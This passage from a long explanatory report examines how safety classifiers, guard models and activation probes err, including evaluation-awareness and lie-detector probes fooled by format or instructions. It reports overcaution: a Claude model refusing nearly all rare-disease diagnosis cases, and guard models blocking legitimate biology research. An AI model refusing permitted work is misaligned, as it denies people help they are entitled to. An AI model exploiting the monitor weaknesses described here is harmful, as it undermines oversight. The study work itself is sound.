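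|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% / 8.6% | 0.84 | 60.7% / 0.7% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 25.1% / 10.0% | 0.84 | 58.9% / 2.1% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| French | 30.3% / 12.1% | 0.80 | 63.0% / 5.0% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 28.7% / 63.4% | 0.59 | 69.0% / 15.9% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi (Latin alphabet) | 19.9% / 77.1% | 0.54 | 56.7% / 40.0% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

In Arabic and romanised Hindi, both guard models ranked the statements only slightly better than chance, which no threshold can fix. Native speakers judged the same statements well, so the statements contain enough information to judge them.

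The toxicity classifier had both a badly placed threshold and poor ranking. Its typical score for a harmless look-alike was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 in both languages, it missed 54.3% of the hate in French and 24.6% in Portuguese, and it flagged 41.9% of the look-alikes in French and 57.8% in Portuguese. Separate thresholds could make these rates more similar, but the classifier would still make many mistakes in both languages because its AUC was only 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese.

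Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 were reliably less accurate than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where native speakers called 55% of the harmless look-alikes hateful. They evidently disagreed with the official labels, so their accuracy was easy to match. The standard in English was unusually high because HateCheck's creators kept only the English statements whose labels most annotators agreed with.

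Larger models improved results much more in some languages than in others. In nine of the languages, average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the larger one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54. PolyGuard did no better in either, although its training data included Arabic and Hindi. Including a language in the training data is evidently not enough, at least if the examples differ from the text the classifier is later used on.

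The study has important limits. Sabadin and colleagues tested the guard models on hate speech, but the models are designed to judge requests to a chatbot. The statements differ between languages, so some may be harder than others. Each language has only about 20 templates for hate without offensive words, which makes the estimates imprecise. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour in conversations, and they argue for that approach in the paper. They tested none of Tuteliq's products.

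When a classifier can't rank messages in a language, translating them into English first may help. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that in 13 of 16 languages, this gave a higher AUC than multilingual classifiers that had not been trained on the same dataset. The comparison used the best combination of translator and English classifier for each language, which favours translation because there were more combinations to choose from.

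### How a language can look fairly treated

The word list missed all of the hate in romanised Hindi because its Hindi words are in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script, and so matched nothing in the Latin alphabet. For the same reason, it flagged none of the harmless look-alikes in romanised Hindi, compared with 52.7% of those in English. A team that counted only false positives, as the one in the running case did, would wrongly conclude that the list treated Hindi speakers best of all.

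The guard models' results were misleading in the same way, but less so. All three had their lowest false positive rate in romanised Hindi and missed more hate there than in any other language. The larger Qwen3Guard's false positive rates varied across the eleven languages no more than chance would produce, but the share of hate it missed ranged from 8.6% to 77.1% depending on the language.

A low false positive rate can thus mean that a filter classifies text in a language accurately or that it rarely flags any of it. Counting the missed abuse distinguishes the two cases and also reveals languages in which both errors are common. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged more harmless text that resembled hate than in any other language, and missed more hate than in any except Hindi.

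The alphabet is a likely reason for the Hindi results, and a team could check by converting the same statements into Devanagari. *Script Gap* (2025) converted romanised medical messages in Indian languages back into their native script and recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the script caused more of the loss than the content did. But the Latin alphabet doesn't always make classification harder. The toxicity classifier in Sabadin and colleagues' study missed only 18.6% of the hate in romanised Hindi. In *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), models gave more consistent verdicts on Urdu in the Latin alphabet than in Urdu script, though each condition had only one dataset.

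## Does the classifier react to topic, source or format instead of harm?

A filter can pick up a shortcut, such as the spelling "yu", from the one forum that supplied its abusive training examples. The risk grows when the harmless examples come from a different place, because anything that distinguishes the two places then predicts the label. Suppose the platform in the running case took its abusive examples from user reports and its harmless ones from an archive of office emails. Almost every email ends with a signature, which the reported messages almost never have. A filter could separate the two sets by checking for signatures, and it would do just as well on test data from the same two sources. Once deployed, it would give high scores to unsigned messages, including those from any group that mostly chats.

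### Identity words in Wikipedia comments

The best-known early example involves identity words. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) studied toxicity classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Words such as "gay" were more common in the toxic comments than in the rest. If, for example, 80 training comments contained "gay" and 60 of them were toxic, a classifier that used only that word would give every comment containing it, including "I am gay", a 75% chance of being toxic.

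Dixon and colleagues measured the effect with template sentences and reduced it by adding harmless comments containing the affected words. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) later compared the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity score on 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic, covering 50 identity terms. The sixth version, developed with these techniques, was less biased but still biased.

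Both versions ranked toxic sentences above harmless ones fairly well when all the sentences named the same group. So the identity word seems mainly to have raised the score of every sentence that contained it, which would push some harmless sentences over a threshold that worked for others.

### Leaving a whole dataset out of training

Classifiers for chatbot prompts can have the same problem. Many of them are probes, simple classifiers whose input is a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to recognise malicious prompts, including requests for harmful content and instructions that attackers hide in emails or documents. The 105,000 prompts came from 17 sources. Six sources contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could label every prompt from these eleven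 correctly by recognising its source.

In the usual test, prompts from all the sources are mixed, and a probe is trained on four fifths of them and tested on the rest. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B tested this way had a ranking quality (AUC) of 0.996. When Fomin left one source at a time out of training and tested the probe on it, AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

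The effect on false positives was especially clear for harmless emails from the energy company Enron. The probe flagged 0.8% of them when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. It flagged only 0.4% of the questions and instructions in Dolly, another harmless collection left out of its training data. The probe may have flagged so many Enron emails because, without Enron, most of the emails in its training data came from collections of attacks. An auditor who compared office workers pasting in emails with people asking general questions would find a large gap between the two groups, and might wrongly blame the way office workers write.

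AUC can fall even if the probe had not learned to recognise the sources, because the missing source may contain a kind of attack that appears nowhere else. The calculation may also exaggerate the fall. It pools scores from 17 different probes, and Fomin found that the best threshold varied widely between them. Pooling such scores can lower AUC even if each probe ranks its own prompts well.

Fomin looked for the shortcuts directly. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's source from the model's activations with 96.6% accuracy, so the probe could have used that information too. Of the 50 features with the most weight in one version of the probe, 14 lost at least half their weight or reversed direction when a particular source was missing from the training data. But removing all 14 changed AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the fall. Other features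 may have carried the same information, since a source usually has many recognisable traits.

Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. One removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source, which lowered performance on unseen sources by 1.75 points. Removing random directions made almost no difference. Information about the source evidently overlaps with information about harm, so a developer can't delete the source information without also losing some of the information about harm.

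Better results on unseen sources don't prove that a probe detects harm, either. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign. This raised average AUC on unseen datasets by up to about 4 points. Asking the model to sort messages into "A" and "B", without explaining the labels, worked about as well for two of the three models. David and Fomin therefore don't claim that their probe measures harmfulness.

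### How far surface features go on their own

An easier test is to train a second classifier on surface features alone, such as length, punctuation, line breaks and single words. If it does nearly as well as the safety classifier on the test data, those results can't show that the safety classifier has learned anything beyond these features.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared probes with a method that only counts words and short phrases. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the probes were more than 98% accurate, and the counting method was 84% to 100% accurate, with most combinations of datasets above 95%. This shows that words are enough to separate those datasets, but the probes might have used something else.

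### Removing the harm and keeping the format

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes relied on by having GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify the new prompts as harmless. GPT-4o then paraphrased the new prompts, changing their structure but keeping their harmless meaning. The table shows the probes' accuracy on prompts based on AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests.

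| Model the probe was built on | Original prompts | Harmless content, same structure | Harmless content, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged about three quarters or more of the harmless prompts that kept the original structure, so something other than harm was raising their scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that it was the phrasing of the instructions.

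The paraphrases are weaker evidence for that conclusion. The harmless training data in this experiment came from Alpaca, which a language model wrote, and paraphrasing by GPT-4o may make any text look more like that data. Paraphrasing the harmful originals would be a useful control. If the probes classified those as harmless too, the paraphrasing would have hidden real harm as well as removing a misleading format.

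The probes reacted to vocabulary as well as structure. Their false positive rates were 40% to 80% on harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

### Does the model recognise a test, or a multiple-choice question?

Some probes are meant to detect whether a language model represents a prompt as part of a test. Developers care about this because a model that detects tests might behave well only during them. But test questions usually look different from ordinary requests. Many are multiple-choice, for example, so a probe could be responding to the format instead. To guard against this, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens.

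Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied format and purpose separately. The four sets of prompts were standard test questions, ordinary user requests, user requests that a language model had rewritten as test questions, and conversational prompts from a test of dialogue. Devbunova trained one probe in the usual way, on only the first two sets, and trained a second on all four so that format no longer predicted the label.

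| Prompts | Usual training: called a test | Training on all four sets: called a test |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in test format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational prompts from a test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests in test format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe no longer performed well when the format changed. Length can't easily explain its errors, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two training sets. Formality can't easily explain them either, because rewriting ordinary requests in an academic tone, without the test layout, had almost no effect.

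The second probe's good results may come from another shortcut. All the conversational test prompts came from one dataset, MuTual, and all the ordinary requests, rewritten or not, came from another, ShareGPT. A probe that recognised ShareGPT's content would do well in every row without representing the purpose of a prompt. The experiment can't rule this out, because the train-test split didn't hold out any source. Devbunova also tested only one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

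The first probe's 94.5% may also not all be errors. A person handed a multiple-choice question by a stranger could reasonably guess that it was a test. The model may likewise have classified the questions as tests, in which case the probe correctly detected that classification, even though it was wrong.

Later studies used tighter controls, with mixed results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts that matched in style, length and topic, and differed only in wording that suggested a test or real use. A probe built this way can still learn to detect particular words, such as "benchmark". In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the best of ten probes reached a median AUC of only 0.661 across four sets of prompts. Another probe reached 0.931 on one set but had a median of 0.485, slightly worse than chance.

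### Lie detectors under the same instructions

Deception probes face similar problems. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that attributes human traits to AI, warns that the probes may react to villainous characters, role-play or high-stakes vocabulary rather than deception. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes for this. They asked language models factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant would normally say.

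In this first test, the instructions alone revealed the label, because every false answer came after an instruction to play a role. The researchers therefore placed the true and false answers after the same role-play instruction. In a separate test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong one obeyed it. For example, a model told to use square brackets might answer 7 + 6 with "(13)" or "[11]". The table shows AUC for Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe ranked every pair in the wrong order.

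| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same instructions | Correct answer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Stories with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
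| The researchers' own data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probes trained on simple statements or on replies to the same prompt passed the first control. But in the formatting test, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, and that one gave reversed scores in some of the other tests. The earlier probes had apparently learned to detect whether the model was obeying, because truth and obedience usually go together in training data.

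von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe partly on cases in which the instructions demanded a wrong answer. Its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to break that link. The 0.976 under role-play is more impressive because the training data contained no such roles. Even there, the true answers came from a neutral assistant and the false ones from a character with a distinctive voice, so style still differed along with truth. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar ones but had an AUC of 0.171 under role-play. There must be further confounders that nobody has identified.

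### Why did Claude Fable 5 flag biologists?

A group can also be defined by profession, such as the biologists whose requests Claude Fable 5 flagged in 2026. Anthropic said at the launch that it had "deliberately tuned the safeguards to be cautious", and it attributed the false positives to the safety margin described earlier.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an 85% cut in biology requests sent to a weaker model. That figure covers all such requests, not only false positives. If the number fell from 400 to 60 per 1,000 biology requests, for example, calculating the false positive rate before or after the change would require knowing how many of the 400 or the 60 were harmless. Fable 5 also still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so many professional biologists gained little.

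The rival explanation is that hazard words trigger the flags. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before the August update, Fable 5 refused 17.4% of MedQA's medical exam questions and 99.4% of the cases in RareBench, which asks for a diagnosis from a list of symptoms. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of either set. The system's records list Fable 5 as the model in every refusal, so it seems no weaker model answered these requests from developers' software in its place.

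Okonkwo and colleagues tested whether terms about death explained the RareBench refusals. Fable 5 refused 100% of the cases with such terms and 98.6% of the others, so they ruled the explanation out. That conclusion is too strong, because no single feature can make much difference to the refusal rate when a system refuses nearly everything.

In a second run with a plainer prompt, Fable 5 again refused 1,011 of the 1,115 cases it had refused the first time. It refused 99.7% of cases in a subset made up largely of severe inherited metabolic disorders, but 48.8% in another subset, where the cases it answered were mostly adult autoimmune diseases. (The paper assigns these rates to the first prompt, but the subset counts add up to the second run's totals.) Inherited disorders such as phenylketonuria aren't infectious and have no obvious link to weapons, so hazard names are a poor explanation for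 this pattern.

The exam questions are harder to interpret. About 92% of the refused MedQA questions came from the stage of the exam that covers basic science, compared with 45% of those that Fable 5 answered. The classifier may be reacting to biological mechanisms in general, or to the names of germs and poisons, which are common in the microbiology and pharmacology parts of basic science.

### Disease names in other companies' filters

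Results from other systems also support the hazard-word explanation. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six guard models on 40 legitimate research tasks. Llama Guard 4 refused 22, Qwen3Guard refused 14, and two others refused 11 each. The tasks that most guards refused all named a disease or hazard. Five of the six refused a toolkit for editing *Salmonella* genomes, a gene drive against malaria, a mouse study of multiple sclerosis and a study of a virus that causes meningitis. Four refused a diagnostic test for Ebola.

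LatchBio suggests that the guards associate these names with danger, but calls this speculation. To test it, we would need to know how many of the accepted tasks also named a disease. If most of them did, the names would explain little. Even Llama Guard 4, which refused the most tasks, accepted the *Salmonella* toolkit.

Some of the guards' outputs indicate possible causes other than topic. Llama Guard 4 classified the Ebola test as "Code Interpreter Abuse", which suggests a reaction to the code or data in the prompt. gpt-oss-safeguard correctly identified the malaria project as defensive but classified its specific engineering design as covered by the written policy. If that reasoning can be trusted, it points to a wide safety margin more than a reaction to the word "malaria".

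Larger tests don't settle whether classifiers react to topic instead of harm. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, gave AI agents 61 tasks adapted from published research, and the agents refused between 7% and 74% of them, depending on the model and the software that ran it. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the tasks and the model itself declined only 4%. Wintermute and colleagues suspect that keywords are the cause, but they chose tasks that often contained such words and would need similar tasks without them to test this. In *BioTIER* (2026), most of the 52 models answered the large majority of harmless biology questions, so over-flagging on that scale isn't typical of all biology questions.

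### A word swap that would separate the explanations

A test of whether a classifier reacts to a hazard word instead of harm has to use the word where it doesn't affect the risk. Editing the genome of a germ that causes disease can be riskier than editing yeast, so if replacing "*Salmonella*" with "yeast" in a request removes the flag, the classifier might be measuring risk correctly.

One way to test whether the classifier reacts to topic instead of harm is to add an irrelevant sentence to two harmless requests. The first request is for a chart of hospital waiting times, and the second is for help designing a yeast genome toolkit. In the added sentence, the user says they have to finish before a talk on either hay fever or *Salmonella*.

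| Request | Talk mentioned | If hazard words trigger flags | If the type of work triggers flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart | Hay fever | Rarely flagged | Rarely flagged |
| Chart | *Salmonella* | Often flagged | Rarely flagged |
| Yeast toolkit | Hay fever | Rarely flagged | Often flagged |
| Yeast toolkit | *Salmonella* | Often flagged | Often flagged |

Outsiders see only whether Fable 5's classifier fired, not its score, so a researcher would need many requests of each kind and several hazard words. If the four flag rates, from top to bottom, were 2%, 6%, 40% and 44%, the hazard word would add 4 points and the type of work 38, making the safety margin the more likely cause. If they were 2%, 40%, 6% and 44%, hazard words would be the more likely cause.

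The second result would be consistent with Anthropic's account. The company may have chosen a wide margin, and the classifier may have learned to recognise content within it partly by hazard words, because those words were common in the training examples of content to block. In that case, narrowing the margin would reduce flags, but biologists who study dangerous germs for harmless reasons would still receive a disproportionate share of them. Anthropic could check this by running the same requests through the launch version and the August version.

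## Can inspecting or repairing a classifier show why it failed?

A team with its own copy of a filter can vary the messages and compare the scores, but it can also look inside the filter for the suspected cause, or fix that cause and see whether the errors go away. Both of these kinds of evidence can support a wrong explanation, even when they seem decisive.

### Which words raised the score?

Word attribution gives each word in a message a number for how much it contributed to the classifier's score. The simplest method, occlusion, deletes a word and scores the message again. If "I murdered that curry" scores 0.8 and drops to 0.2 without "murdered", the word's attribution is 0.6. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the score is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word.

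Attribution methods often disagree, so Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested them on classifiers with a known shortcut in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They inserted made-up symbols into some Wikipedia comments and labelled those comments as toxic or non-toxic according to the symbol. Classifiers trained on these data labelled new comments with the symbols almost perfectly, while classifiers trained without them did no better than chance. The first group must therefore have relied on the symbols, so a good attribution method should have ranked the symbols as most important.

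| Attribution method | Symbol ranked first: BERT | Symbol ranked first: LSTM, an older type of network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, summarised by its size | 99% | 37% |
| Gradient, summarised by its average | 41% to 44% | 59% |
| Gradient multiplied by the word's own numbers | 41% | 100% |
| LIME, which hides many random sets of words | 100% | 100% |

Two of the gradient methods nearly always found the shortcut in one classifier but usually missed it in the other. Even LIME was unreliable when the shortcut depended on two symbols appearing together, and its precision for BERT fell to 59%. To find out which method works on its own filter, a team could plant a shortcut in a copy of it. But attribution is a poor way to find shortcuts such as length or layout, which don't belong to any one word. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) raises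 a similar concern about medical images, where nobody may have thought to look for the misleading signal.

Attribution is more useful for finding individual decisions that depend on an identity word. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) swapped the identity words in comments, such as those for Black and white people, and measured how much a model's confidence in its verdict changed. They used a gradient method to divide 4,000 verdicts into two equal groups, according to how strongly it attributed each verdict to the identity words. Confidence changed by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the high-attribution group and 0.09 points in the low-attribution group.

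Attributions did not reliably show which of several models was fairest. Swapping words in a few hundred comments and measuring how the output changed worked better and usually took less computing. Attributions can still suggest which words to swap.

### When a probe learns the answer itself

Researchers can use probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to look for attributes that no single word carries. If a probe can identify dialect speakers from the filter's activations, that doesn't show that the filter penalises the dialect. The probe may have learned to recognise the dialect without much help from the filter, or the filter may represent the dialect without using it in its decisions.

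Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed the first gap in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might have tag 37 wherever it appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so a probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising each word's tag.

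A probe with one hidden layer was 97.3% accurate on the real task and 92.8% accurate on the random one. A simpler linear probe did almost as well on the real task (97.2%) but much worse on the random one (71.2%). Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. It was 4.5 points for the probe with a hidden layer and 26.0 for the linear probe, so the linear probe's result is better evidence about ELMo.

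*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using control tasks as that baseline. A control task gives a word the same tag in every sentence, unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting models, describes them as a way to check a probe.

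A newer version of this control would suit the running case. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help it answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, and probes trained on the real labels did better than the control in all 50 cases in the main analysis. The team could likewise shuffle the dialect labels among messages on the same topic. If a probe did equally well with the shuffled labels, it would be detecting topic.

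### When the filter doesn't use what the probe finds

Suppose the filter calculates two numbers for each message, one for threatening language and one for dialect, and bases its score only on the first. A probe could use the second number to identify every dialect speaker, but changing that number would not change which messages the filter flags.

Real models contain unused information of this kind. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the models only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe identified tense from the activations of one such model with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a similar model trained on sentences in mixed tenses.

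Much of the information came from word representations the models had inherited from earlier training on general text. When the researchers started from random word representations instead, the probe's accuracy for that type of model was only about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Many guard models also start as general language models, which have probably learned to tell dialects apart in order to predict text. A successful dialect probe is therefore weak evidence that dialect affects what a model flags.

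To find out whether a model uses an attribute, researchers can remove it from the activations and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe to detect a property, deleted the direction it relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy.

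| Property | Probe's accuracy | BERT's accuracy without the property | BERT's accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe could detect where phrases start, but deleting that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the information in an earlier layer, so the result applies only to the layer they tested.

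Deletion can also remove too much. BERT's accuracy fell to 7.1% when the researchers deleted information about the grammatical relations between words. When they supplied the correct relations and retrained the final layers, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the deletion had destroyed other useful information. In a filter, deleting information about dialect might also delete information about slang that the filter needs to recognise threats.

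The team could delete the dialect directions from its filter and check both error rates, then repeat the test with random directions. Suppose deleting the dialect directions cut the false positive rate for dialect speakers from 8% to 4% and the filter still caught as much abuse as before, while deleting random directions left the false positive rate near 8%. The filter was then probably using information about the dialect, but the result would not show whether it had learned to do so from wrong labels or from a lopsided sample.

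### Do models recognise harm in languages where they fail to refuse?

Chatbots that refuse a harmful request in English often answer it in a language with little online text. One explanation is that they don't recognise the harm in that language. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested this in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* by examining and changing activations in three chat models. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages with plenty of online text and 43.9% in six with little, such as Amharic and Swahili.

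The researchers averaged a model's activations for harmful prompts in the ten well-resourced languages, did the same for harmless prompts, and took the difference. Scaled to length 1, this difference is the "harmfulness direction" *v*. A prompt *x* with activations *h*(*x*) then has the harmfulness score

*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*.

The score separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other languages too. Its ranking quality (AUC) was above 0.85 for most languages, including some where the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful requests.

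Aziz and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects behaviour. When they deleted it in the well-resourced languages, refusals of harmful requests fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama. In the six languages with little online text, harmful prompts tended to score lower, and adding more of the direction often restored refusals. So the models often had a signal for harm in these languages, but it was too weak to trigger a refusal.

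This is good evidence that the models have some information about harm in these languages. It is weaker evidence that they recognise harm as well as they do in English, because a lower score may mean that the model understood the request less well. The separation may also partly reflect differences in format, because the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and two similar collections, and the harmless ones from Alpaca. *False Sense of Security* showed that a probe trained on such data can react to how an instruction is phrased.

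Aziz and colleagues tried their classifiers on harmful prompts from two other collections, and the best ones for Gemma reached balanced accuracies of 93.3% and 90.2%. But the harmless prompts again came from Alpaca, so a classifier that recognised Alpaca's style could also have done well. Harmless requests with the same structure as the harmful ones, such as "How to make a bread", would be a better control.

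The researchers then used the direction as a repair. A small classifier determined whether to add or delete the direction, after being adjusted with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. In the six languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. GPT-4o-mini probably counted too many refusals, since human reviewers disagreed with 32 of the 146 it identified in a sample.

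The remaining failures had different causes in different models. For Gemma, the small classifier missed the harm in 94% of these failures. For Qwen, it correctly identified the harm in 68% of them, but adding the direction still didn't make the model refuse. A better threshold could therefore help Gemma much more than Qwen.

The study tested chatbots' own refusals, so it doesn't explain why guard models were barely better than chance at ranking hate speech above other text in Arabic and romanised Hindi. A similar test on those guard models could show whether their activations separate harmful text from harmless text better than their final scores do. Changing activations can reduce errors in guard models too. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that suppressing a small set of internal components reduced the errors caused by a shortcut in several guard models,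 including Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard.

### Training a classifier to ignore dialect

Developers can also try to keep a filter from learning about dialect in the first place. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training, which trains two models against each other. One model converts each tweet into numbers and uses them to detect abuse. The other, called the adversary, is trained to predict from the same numbers whether the tweet is in African American English (AAE). The first model is trained both to detect abuse and to make the adversary's predictions no better than chance.

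Xia and colleagues used the two tweet collections that Sap and colleagues studied. On the larger one, the classifier called 17.7% of non-offensive AAE tweets offensive, down from 20.9%, and its overall accuracy fell by less than a point. On the smaller one, the rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in that test set toxic, so the method could have helped only the other 49.

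This repair is weak evidence about the cause. The paper gives false positive rates only for AAE, so the classifier may have become more lenient towards everyone. The adversary could still detect the dialect, with accuracy only about 2 to 10 points lower than at the start. With longer training, the classifier became much worse at detecting abuse. That might be because dialect and abuse share vocabulary, or because text was labelled abusive because of its dialect, in which case a classifier that ignored dialect would match the labels less often.

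### Changing the training or correcting the labels

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared changing the training method with changing the labels. All the classifiers were based on RoBERTa, an early language model, and trained on tweets from the larger collection. One method trained a second model to predict the labels from dialect alone, so that the main model would learn mainly what dialect couldn't predict. Another trained the classifier on only the third of the tweets that were hardest to classify.

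To correct the labels, the researchers used GPT-3 to translate AAE tweets that had been labelled toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier labelled the translation harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and, on average, agreed with 84% of them.

They measured false positives on AAE tweets, and also flag rates for tweets by people who had reported their race.

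| Training data or method | False positive rate, AAE tweets | African American authors flagged | White authors flagged | Gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 points |
| Discounting dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 |
| Random third | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 5.0 |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 |

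Training on the hardest third of the data lowered the false positive rate on AAE by about three points. Comparison with a random third rules out the smaller amount of data as the reason. But white authors' tweets were also flagged less often, so the gap by race hardly changed, which is why a team should check both groups.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that correcting labels works better than debiasing a model trained on biased labels. Their results support this as practical advice, but they don't show that wrong labels caused the errors. Every correction changed an AAE tweet's label from toxic to harmless, which would make a classifier more lenient towards AAE even if the original labels were right. A useful control would be to make the same change to 954 randomly chosen AAE tweets labelled toxic. If that lowered the false positive rate just as much, the improvement would not depend on which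 tweets were relabelled.

The translations also changed vocabulary. For example, GPT-3 turned "forget about yo ass" into "forget about you", so the classifier learned from the new labels that some tweets with swear words are harmless. The improvement could come from better labels, weaker penalties for particular words, or both.

Later studies haven't found a method that works everywhere. In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025, first written in 2020), Iftimie and Zinn found that success in reducing bias against AAE depended heavily on how the training data had been put together. None of the methods that Wang and colleagues compared improved every measure of fairness for every group. One method was to train BERT on extra copies of comments with the identity words swapped. For race, this made the classifier less sensitive to the identity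 words, and the average change in confidence after a swap fell from 3.2 to 0.5 points. But its errors on real comments about the two groups became less equal, and the gap in false positive rates rose from 0.5 to 5.9 points.

A repair can also change a model's answers without removing the information behind the bias. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that the harder they pushed models towards unbiased answers, the more information about the bias the activations contained. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports the same pattern. Both studies concerned general language tasks, not toxicity. They don't show that the repairs failed, since a model can represent an attribute without using it. However, a probe can't confirm that a successful repair removed the cause of the bias.

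### Predicting which errors will disappear

Moving one group's threshold can close a gap whatever its cause. A team that wants to learn about the cause should therefore predict, before trying a repair, which errors it will remove and which will remain.

Suppose the filter wrongly flags 80 of 1,000 harmless dialect messages, and the team suspects that the word "murder" is a cause. The team predicts that adding harmless training messages with that word will remove most of the false positives that contain it and few of the others. The table compares this repair with raising the threshold for dialect speakers.

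| Errors on dialect messages | Before | After adding "murder" examples | After raising the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages with "murder" flagged | 50 | 1 | 19 |
| Harmless quotations of abuse flagged | 20 | 19 | 7 |
| Other harmless messages flagged | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Total false positives per 1,000 | 80 | 30 | 30 |
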